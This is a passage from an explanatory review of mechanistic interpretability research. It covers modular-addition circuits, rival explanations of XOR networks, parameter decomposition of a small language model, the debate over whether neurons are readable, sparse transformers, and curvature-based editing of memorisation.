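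They repeated the analysis on 151 networks trained from different random starts. In 100 of these, every neuron's input frequency matched its output frequency, and in 54 of the 100 the shifts were spread roughly evenly, as good rectangles should be. So the explanation describes many of the networks well, but not all.

They also explained why the main network's final scores fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula (98% of the variation, against 86%), even though the network used the pizza mechanism. Someone who classified it by its scores alone would have wrongly called it a clock. Each neuron also has a weaker second frequency, usually double the first, which adds a term proportional to −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) to the right answer's score. For 4 + 10 on a clock, *a* − *b* corresponds to half a turn, so this term is largest exactly where the pizza method contributes nothing.

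### Turning an explanation into a proof

One way to grade an explanation of a network is to use it in a proof about the network's performance. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced the idea with small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it, a program called a verifier takes the weights and the explanation and returns a performance level the network is guaranteed to reach. An explanation that captures how the network works should allow a guarantee close to the network's real performance, with little computation.

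For modular addition, obtaining the guarantee without trying all 12,769 sums is valuable because it is possible only if the explanation has captured some real structure. The guarantee itself is of little use, since a computer can try every sum in moments.

Yip and colleagues used their integral to calculate an upper bound on the feed-forward layer's error without testing every input. The bound was 48–70%, depending on the frequency. Any bound under 100% means that the explanation is informative, but the real error was 3–5%. Much of the gap comes from the uneven spacing of the rectangles. The sum is too high where they crowd together and too low where they are sparse, and these errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues did not know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently, so their proof had to assume no cancellation. They attributed the gap to an incomplete understanding of the integration.

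*Compact Proofs* encountered a similar obstacle in "structureless errors", small departures from the explanation that follow no known pattern. A proof must allow for the possibility that these errors all act in the same direction. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations gave better guarantees for modular addition and related operations. But people still wrote the proofs by hand, which the paper describes as the main obstacle to using them on larger models.

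### One algorithm or several?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same abstract algorithm. They compare both with a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which combines remainders to identify a number. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In their account, each frequency provides a vaguer clue than a remainder does, because it favours a group of answers that lie close together on its circle. The network gives its highest score to the answer that the clues jointly favour. They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the numbers they found in trained networks followed this pattern.

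Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They plotted the totals, before the ReLU step, of all the neurons that share a frequency, for every pair of inputs. A clock should produce the edge of a circle, because only the sum of the two inputs matters, while a pizza should produce a filled disc, because the distance between them matters too. They found a disc even in a trained network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a clock, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

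This is strong evidence that the first account misdescribed an important step, but weaker evidence that all the networks work in the same way. Networks with normal and fixed attention still differed significantly on every measure that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tried, and by a wide margin on one that Zhong and colleagues had designed to separate them. Some neurons in the networks with normal attention also contained a wave that depends on the sum of the inputs, as in the clock. McCracken and colleagues compare their shared algorithm to a general method for searching a network of connections, which programmers can write in many ways. The networks may well be the same at that level of detail, but a full reading of one network's weights would have to include the details that differ.

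He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, offer a "full mechanistic interpretation" of a simpler network, with 512 neurons and no attention, that adds modulo 23. They say that earlier work had not fully explained how the neurons combine. Each neuron learns one of the 11 possible frequencies, and all 11 appear in the network. For each frequency, the neurons' shifts spread evenly around the circle. A single neuron gives a noisy signal, but the even spread cancels the noise, so the right answer wins by something like a majority vote. The trained network used ReLU neurons, but the main proofs cover neurons that square their totals.

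By October 2026, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) treated the question of which circuit these networks use as answered and examined why training produces it. McCracken and colleagues were less sure that the account was complete. They did not know how many neurons each frequency needs, or why adding a second layer or trainable vectors for the inputs reduces the number of frequencies from about half the modulus to a handful. They suggested that the network might be learning "something significantly different that both we, and prior work, fail to see".

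### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Even when a reading has no gaps, other readings might fit equally well. The four-weight memory showed that this can happen with a single matrix. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how serious the problem is in networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations and test them.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or "the first is 1 and the second is not, or the second is 1 and the first is not". These use different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which of them a network follows.

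Méloux and colleagues tried the two usual strategies. The first is to find a part of the network that performs the task, called a circuit, and then interpret it. They tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logical steps that agreed with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

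The second strategy starts with an algorithm and searches for it in the network. To test a match, researchers change the neurons that supposedly hold an intermediate step and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 different ways in total to match them to the network.

The counts depend on what qualifies as a separate explanation. Two circuits that differ by one harmless connection presumably count twice, so there may be far fewer than 85 truly different explanations. But the search also left out explanations in which several neurons together represent one step, and including those would raise the count. Whatever the right count is, both algorithms passed the second test, and they can't both be the one algorithm the network uses.

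The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

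Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in their experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which this is unavoidable. Two explanations are equally simple, and a symmetry of the network turns one into the other, so any criterion that respects the symmetry must rank them equally. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, in which an explanation must account for every part of the network and justify anything it leaves out.

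They also discuss the reply that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. On this view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does. Nanda and colleagues' reading meets this standard because it correctly predicted which ten directions the network needed, and that prediction was correct whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

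The reply is weaker when people rely on the explanation for more than it has predicted. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers explanations that a company files with a regulator, and finds that the evidence for a circuit can change between defensible choices of analysis. If one explanation implies that a model ignores a person's age and an equally good one implies that it doesn't, the regulator needs to know which is true. *The Dead Salmons* adds that usefulness needs testing too, since an explanation can seem useful by chance.

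Modular addition is an unusually favourable case because the researchers already knew the rule and the mathematics that suits it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* remarks about an earlier theory that analysing the weights as waves assumes that waves are relevant to modular addition. Without that idea, the first weight matrix would have looked like 113 arbitrary lists of numbers.

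## Can a language model's weights be split into parts that a person can read?

Nobody knows a formula for predicting English text, so a researcher studying a language model has nothing like the waves that made modular addition readable. Instead, a program can search for the natural parts of the weights, and researchers can work out afterwards what each part does. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this for a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, using a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They found about 10,000 parts in use, many with a role that can be described in a few words. Four of the eight team members work at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, and some of their colleagues there have since argued that the network's own neurons are already readable enough.

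### Choosing among the possible splits

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_{c} v_c u_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

As in the associative memory, each piece detects one direction, $u_c$, and writes another, $v_c$. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder Δ is whatever the pieces don't cover.

Any matrix has infinitely many splits of this kind, and the weights alone don't determine which to use. The memory made of four weights, for example, could be split equally well along the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) or along (1, 0) and (0, 1). VPD therefore looks for a split in which each input needs as few pieces as possible. If the keys reaching the layer are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first split needs only one piece for each input, because the other returns (0, 0), whereas the second split needs both. If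 the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second split needs fewer pieces. So the best split depends on the text that passes through the model. VPD measures what an input needs by the model's final output, which takes the later layers into account too.

### When is a piece unneeded?

A piece is unneeded on an input if removing it doesn't change the output. Trying every piece on every token would take far too long, so Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to predict which pieces are needed. For each piece and each token, it gives a number *g*, the causal importance, from 0 (unneeded) to 1 (needed). Judging by its dimensions, the second network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model under study. Nobody has to read this network, because the program tests its predictions by removing pieces.

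Removing all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once and checking whether the output stays the same is too weak a test, because two pieces can cancel. If piece A adds 3 to a word's score and piece B subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged. A description of the network that left out both would therefore pass, even though removing either one alone changes the score by 3. Such pairs may well be common, given how many parts with opposing effects Ahmad and colleagues found in larger models.

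Bushnaq and colleagues describe an even worse failure. Someone could invent a separate part for every training example, designed so that this part alone gives the right output for its example, and label all the other parts as unneeded for that example. They could then add one last part that makes the total equal the real weights. This collection would pass the weak test perfectly, although it is only a lookup table and has nothing to do with how the network computes.

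VPD therefore requires that the output survive the removal of the unneeded pieces in *any* combination, including partial removals. Pieces A and B both fail this test, so VPD must count both as needed. The lookup table fails as well, since leaving a few of the other invented parts switched on would spoil the output. To try a combination, the program multiplies each piece by a mask:

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

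Here *r* is any number from 0 to 1. If *g* is 1, the mask is always 1 and the piece runs at full strength. If *g* is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, so the piece may run at full strength, be weakened or be removed entirely. With *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, the piece runs at 60% of its strength.

The program chooses some of the *r* values at random and others to do the most damage, by repeatedly nudging them in whichever direction makes the output worse. Random choices alone were not enough, because when the team trained a decomposition with only those, the worst-case search could later find combinations of "unneeded" pieces whose removal made the model perform worse than random guessing.

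But an unlimited search for the worst case would be unfair. In a network with superposition, hundreds of idle pieces each add a little positive or negative interference, which roughly cancels out. On a given sentence, the search could remove every idle piece whose interference was negative and keep the rest, and the remaining interference would add up and swamp the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the search use the same *r* values for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find faults that recur.

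### Five terms

The pieces and the importance network train together, to make one total small:

$$L = \beta_1 L_{\text{worst}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{few}} + \beta_4 L_{\text{frequent}} + \beta_5 L_{\text{remainder}}$$

The first two terms measure how far the output moves under worst-case and random masks. The third grows with the causal importances, so it favours using few pieces on each token. The last grows with the size of the remainder, which stops the program from leaving useful weights there.

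The fourth term favors splitting a piece that does two unrelated jobs. The third term doesn't favor this split, because one of the two new pieces would be needed whenever the old one was. The fourth term does so by applying a slightly higher penalty per use to pieces that are used more often. In a batch of 1,000 tokens, a piece needed on 500 of them incurs a penalty of about 9.0 units per use, while two pieces needed on 250 tokens each incur about 8.0 units per use.

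VPD had two predecessors. Attribution-based parameter decomposition introduced the idea of splitting a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, with few parts used on any one input. Stochastic parameter decomposition reduced the compute this required by using rank-one parts, an importance network and random masks, but researchers had applied it mostly to toy models and never to a whole language model.

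### Ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a target model, a transformer with four layers and 67 million weights, on a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which hold about 28 million of the weights, but not the table of token vectors, which holds the rest. The program could use up to 38,912 pieces and ended up using 9,972. The model needed an average of 205 of these to process a token.

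| What is switched on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Every piece at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
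| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss. By this measure, masking discards most of what the model learned, because it recovers only 8% to 27% of the training compute. The damage looks smaller in the loss itself, where a rise from 2.71 to 2.94 lowers the typical probability of the right next token from about 6.7% to 5.3%. Both descriptions are fair, because a model makes most of its progress early in training, and the 205 pieces tend to miss the small improvements that come later.

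The worst-case results are more troubling. Bushnaq and colleagues ran a worst-case search that altered only the pieces marked as unneeded and the remainder. They then measured how far the masked model's predictions diverged from the original's, on a scale where 0 means identical and giving every token the same probability would score at most 10.8. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, and 25.3 after 160, which is far worse than giving every token the same probability.

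People might never choose such a combination by accident, so Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that someone might really want to make. They admit that they don't know how much robustness that is. The amount matters because they hope to explain a model one sentence at a time and then add the explanations together. Adding them means switching on pieces that one sentence needs and another doesn't. If the extra pieces can disturb the output, the separate explanations may not combine into an explanation of the model.

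### What the pieces do

A piece of an attention matrix in this model is two lists of 768 numbers, which are no easier to read than the original weights. To find out what a piece does, the team collected examples of the tokens for which it is necessary. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then used 30 of these examples to write a label of about eight words for each piece.

Many of the roles are easy to recognise. In the second attention layer, one piece matters on the word "it", another on line breaks and the ends of texts, and a third on "and", "or" and "but". The team tested the pieces by showing a language model several passages that needed the same piece, plus one that did not, and asking it to find the odd one out. Once they ignored importances below 0.1, VPD's pieces did about as well in this test as the units of the leading rival method. The labels can be wrong, however. Two pieces mostly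 respond near the start of a text, but their labels do not reflect this at all.

VPD also found attention pieces that span several heads, which removing one head at a time would obscure. An attention layer has one set of matrices for deciding which earlier tokens to look at (queries and keys) and another for what to copy from them (values and outputs). One query piece and one key piece, each needed on more than 96% of tokens, together direct several heads towards recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces had very little effect. Looking back at the previous token is usually attributed to a particular head, and this model has one that does it more than the others, but hardly any query or key piece was confined to a single head.

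### How the model arrives at "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues kept their pieces fixed and looked for the smallest set that could make this one prediction. They first used the weak test, switching off everything outside the set, and found that six pieces were enough.

Four of the six pieces form a path that carries the princess's gender. Two pieces in the first feed-forward layer respond to "princess". A value piece in the last attention layer picks up the result, and an output piece moves it to the position of "lost", where the model predicts the next word. Removing that output piece from the complete model changed its top prediction to "his". The other two pieces, in the third feed-forward layer, respond to "lost" as a verb and make a pronoun more likely.

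The explanation also works for "The lady lost". But the six pieces predict "her" with more confidence than the whole model does, which is a reason to doubt the explanation. The team repeated the search with worst-case masks, and it kept 150 pieces instead of six.

| Probability of "her" | Six pieces | 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| All other pieces off | 89.5% | 100.0% |
| Other pieces at random strengths | 96.9% | 99.9% |
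| Other pieces at their most harmful | under 0.05% | 44.3% |

The six pieces promote "her" but do not suppress the many paths that favour other words. Most of the 150 pieces presumably help suppress those paths, though Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand every piece. They suspect that much of the earlier research on circuits has the same fault, because it tested a circuit by switching off everything else. The 85 circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted for XOR passed only this weaker test, so a stricter one might rule some of them out.

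For "The prince lost", the model gives "his" a probability of 51.2%, and the strict search found 160 pieces. Ninety-five of the 150 pieces from the princess sentence reappeared in the same positions, including those that respond to "lost", but the path that carries femaleness did not. The weak test again produced a set of six pieces. When the team ran the princess sentence with the six pieces from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". The model seems to predict the male pronoun unless something overrides it.

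A second example shows how specific a piece can be. After the text "< u , v", the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 54.7%. Removing two feed-forward pieces lowered this to 4.6%. The model still predicted a closing symbol, but of the wrong kind, such as a round bracket.

### Rewriting one piece by hand

If a label is right, a person should be able to use it to change the model predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but barely respond to the same character elsewhere. They edited one of these pieces to write the direction that raises the score of the letter "o" in place of its original direction. The model should then complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o", and continue text after ordinary colons as before.

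The edit worked as intended, but fine-tuning on enough examples worked better. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to a matrix. For the same effect, LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers also say they cherry-picked the task because the model happened to have several pieces devoted to emoticons.

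The experiment is still better evidence about the original weights than an edit with ROME, because the team kept the piece's existing key and relied on it to pick out emoticons. If the label had been wrong, the letter "o" would have appeared in the wrong places. A hackathon project on the same model, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, trained only selected pieces. Its results improved when it trained only the one piece specific to German.

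### Are the pieces better than transcoders?

The main alternative to VPD is to train a separate network, called a transcoder, to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input, rather than splitting the layer's weights. A transcoder has many more units than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at once, which tends to make each one easier to interpret. A cross-layer transcoder has units that contribute to several layers. Both kinds may reproduce the original outputs accurately but compute them differently.

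Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward layers of their model, first with transcoders and then with VPD's needed pieces. When they trained each method in its standard way, VPD raised the loss less for a given number of active units, however they counted the units. But this comparison favoured VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final output while transcoders usually train on each layer's output. When the team trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD's overall advantage disappeared.

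A difference in reliability remained. A transcoder in a later layer can receive either the original model's activations or the slightly wrong ones that the earlier replacements produce. The table shows how much the loss rose in each case for transcoders that each imitate one layer.

| | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations from earlier replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
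| Transcoders trained on activations from earlier replacements | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders did best in the setting they were trained for and failed badly in the other setting. They had apparently learned to compensate for particular errors, which lowers the loss but isn't something the original layers do. VPD never had the lowest loss by much, if at all, but it behaved much the same in both settings.

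Transcoders also tend to split features when more units are available, replacing one broad unit with several narrow ones. The number of "concepts" in the model therefore seems to depend on the size of the transcoder. VPD, by contrast, used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces whether the team gave it half the usual number or four times as many, which is good evidence that it doesn't create extra pieces just because more are available.

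VPD has not necessarily found *the* parts of the model. When the team ran it again from different random starts, it produced rather different pieces. They matched each piece's written direction with the most similar one from another run, and the average similarity was 0.48, where 1 is identical. For whole pieces, it was only 0.28. Single-layer transcoders trained in the standard way scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, which would again raise the problem of rival explanations. If so, a piece's label can be accurate even though the list of pieces depends partly on the run.

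The paper acknowledges other limits. Its diagrams show which pieces influence which, but not how one piece's output is turned into another's input, so nobody could run the model from the diagrams. It offers no general measure of how simple a piece is. The model has 67 million weights, which is very small for a language model.

### Were neurons readable all along?

VPD is based on the view that neurons, heads and layers are often the wrong units. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) challenged this view for neurons. Cammarata also works at Goodfire and helped establish the older view, which rested on examples such as an image-classifier neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

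Cammarata now thinks the field misread those examples. The classifier's last layer had seemed almost entirely unreadable because a flaw in the network's design made its deep layers learn poorly. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes most of what still looks like a jumble to the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it detected unrelated things.

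In an essay on interpreting neurons, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata roughly estimates that 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 attempt found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata's estimate depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the 90% figure.

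The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements from a mixture-of-experts model, whose feed-forward layers consist of many sub-networks (the experts), only a few of which run on each token. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Given only that description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a vague description would often be enough. A harder test was to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using the simulated values in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

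Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view at Anthropic by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in an 8-billion-weight model responds to two apparently unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron that added one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another would pass their test but still have two functions.

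Their finding about facts bears on the search for where a model stores the Space Needle's location. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. If that holds widely, it was misguided to look for the one layer or the handful of neurons that hold a fact, but a fact spread across many neurons can still be readable. Shone and Dunlap (2026) add a practical argument in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. By comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original, they could help an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden.

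The sharpest reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, though by much less in some. The same post notes that the figures from Tigges and colleagues leave out one expert that runs on every token. When that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

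This shows that readable neurons would not by themselves make a readable model. A person could check the label of any one neuron, but it would be impractical to follow 286,000 of them to see why a model chose a word. The claim that most neurons have one job could still be true, but inneratom-ai has yet to test it.

The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron's output weights form a rank-one piece, with a key that selects only that neuron and a value that is whatever the neuron adds to the residual stream. Its input weights form another. VPD could therefore have produced single neurons as its pieces if that gave the best split. It did not do so in the model's second layer, where it used only 462 pieces for both feed-forward matrices, although the layer has 3,072 neurons. Either each piece combines many neurons, or most neurons in that layer do very little. One small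 model can't settle the dispute, and Cammarata's evidence comes from much larger ones. VPD has less competition in attention layers, since the debate about neurons concerns only the feed-forward layers.

### Training a model to be readable

Both camps work on models that have already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried instead to make a language model's weights simple from the start by forcing most of them to be zero throughout training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections to follow.

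They then pruned these models down to the parts, or circuits, needed for simple Python tasks. One task was to end quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The model used one neuron that detected quotation marks and another that distinguished single from double. A later attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. These steps can very nearly be written as a rule in words, and each corresponds to a few weights that anyone can look up. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models with the same performance. However, the team tested them by fixing everything outside the circuit at its average value, and the case of the princess shows how much that kind of test can miss.

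At a given size, a model with fewer non-zero weights predicts text less well. Using larger models eased this trade-off between readability and ability, but Gao and colleagues could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Understanding a sparse model also doesn't explain how other models work, so they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with extra connections that translate between the activations of the two. The aim was that changing a readable neuron in the sparse model would have a matching effect in the ordinary one. Their results were preliminary.

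## What do very small perturbations reveal?

Changing a network's weights by a tiny amount avoids two of the problems with ablation. The network still works almost exactly as before, and nothing has been removed that needs replacing.

Calculating the response also takes little compute, because one calculation covers every weight, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each part. But the result applies only to weights very close to their trained values.

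### Steep and flat directions

Training stops when small changes to the weights no longer lower the loss much, so the slope of the loss is close to zero in every direction. Curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as the weights move, therefore determines how fast perturbing them raises the loss.

Suppose that a network has only two weights, *a* and *b*, that its output is their sum, and that the right output is 5. With squared error as the loss,

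$$L = (a + b - 5)^2$$

and training might end at *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, where the loss is zero.

| Change | *a* | *b* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Raise *a* by 0.1 | 2.1 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Raise both by 0.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 0.04 |
| Raise *a* and lower *b* by 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 0 |

Raising the weights *a* and *b* together is a steep direction, and raising one while lowering the other is a flat one. Training fixed the sum of the weights but left their difference free. An experimenter who tested one weight at a time would find that *a* and *b* matter equally, but would miss that training fixed only their sum.

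In a real network, the second derivatives that describe the curvature form a grid called the Hessian, with a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

### Removing the flat directions

Language models can recite long passages of their training text. According to Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Llama 3.1 70B can write out nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from a chapter heading and two words. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used loss curvature to separate the weights behind such recitation from weights with more general uses.

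In earlier work, *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2024) linked memorisation to high curvature, measuring how strongly a network had memorised a training example by the curvature of the loss around that example. Averaging over many examples reverses the pattern, because directions that matter greatly to single examples look almost flat on average. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 passages, and each depends on its own direction in the weights, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the others. Each direction then has an average curvature of only 0.1. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of just 5 for every passage, but its average is then also 5.

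Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights and public training data. They ran about 20 million tokens through it. At each feed-forward matrix they recorded the activations going in, *a*, and the gradients at its output, *g*, which measure how fast the loss would change with each output number. An approximation called K-FAC estimates the curvature from two averages:

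$$F \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^{\top}], \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}]$$

*G* and *A* each give a set of orthogonal directions. Pairing an output direction $u_i$ with an input direction $v_j$ gives a rank-one piece, and the weight matrix is again a sum of such pieces. The curvature of a piece is roughly $\lambda_i \mu_j$, where $\lambda_i$ is the average squared gradient along $u_i$ and $\mu_j$ is the average squared activation along $v_j$. A piece therefore has high curvature if its input is often strong and the loss is sensitive to its output. Because the directions must be orthogonal, these pieces can't match overlapping features as closely as VPD's can.

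The team edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. They kept just enough of the steepest pieces to make up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. Ranking the pieces requires no examples of memorised text, though the team used some to choose the layers.

To test recitation, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorised and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested whether it could supply the last eight tokens of famous quotations. The table compares their edit with two others. One deletes the parts that contribute least to the matrix itself, without measuring curvature. The other uses a mask trained on passages like those in the first test.

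| OLMo-2 7B | Recites training passages | Recites quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Flattest pieces deleted | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Smallest parts of the matrix deleted | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Trained mask | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The mask was much less effective on quotations, which it had not seen in training. But the edit that ignored curvature did about as well as the one that used it, so these figures are weak evidence that curvature matters. The evidence is stronger in a version with 1 billion weights, where recitation of quotations fell to 27.7% with the edit that used curvature and 39.6% with the one that ignored it.

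The effect is stronger still in an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues had given 10% of its training images random labels, which the network could learn only by memorising them. Deleting flat pieces cut the share of these images that received their memorised label from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised the share that received the right label from 10.5% to 66.5%. The network could evidently recognise most of these images once it stopped recalling the random labels. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, compared with 67.8% for the edit that did not use curvature.

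The edit to the language model also affected some abilities far more than others.

| Kind of task | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model repeated the original's reasoning word for word but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on facts fell most for the rarer kinds. It dropped by 78% for the heads of companies but barely changed for countries' largest cities.

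This localises knowledge only coarsely. It suggests that sums and rare facts depend on weights that few inputs use, but it does not show which fact any piece of the weights holds. It also does not explain why arithmetic is fragile. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and they do not claim to have erased the memorised text, which further training might bring back.

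### Shifting the training data slightly

Average curvature can't show which weights matter for computer code and which for legal writing. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked how each component of a network would respond if its training data contained slightly more of one kind of text. They call this response a susceptibility, after the quantity in physics that measures how a material's magnetisation changes in a weak magnetic field.

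Retraining the network for every kind of text would be slow. Baker and colleagues instead consider a cloud of networks around the trained one, each with slightly different weights, in which networks with a lower loss are more common. Changing the data changes each network's loss, and therefore how common it is. The susceptibility of a component *C* is

$$\chi_C = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle \phi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C, \Delta L)$$

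Here *h* is the share of new text in the mixture, and $\phi_C$ is how much the overall loss rises when only the weights of *C* move away from their trained values. The angle brackets mean an average over the cloud. The change in loss, Δ*L*, is a network's loss on the new text minus its loss on the usual mixture, and *nβ* sets how strongly the cloud is weighted towards low loss.

The covariance on the right measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Adding some new text to the data would make the networks that do well on that text slightly more common. If those networks also tend to have a low $\phi_C$, the average $\phi_C$ would fall. We can use the covariance to calculate by how much from the original cloud, without changing the data.

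For example, suppose a cloud contains just two equally common networks, and disturbing one attention head raises the overall loss by 0.1 in the first and 0.3 in the second.

| | Δ*L* in network 1 | Δ*L* in network 2 | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.02 |
| Text B | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.02 |
| Text C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

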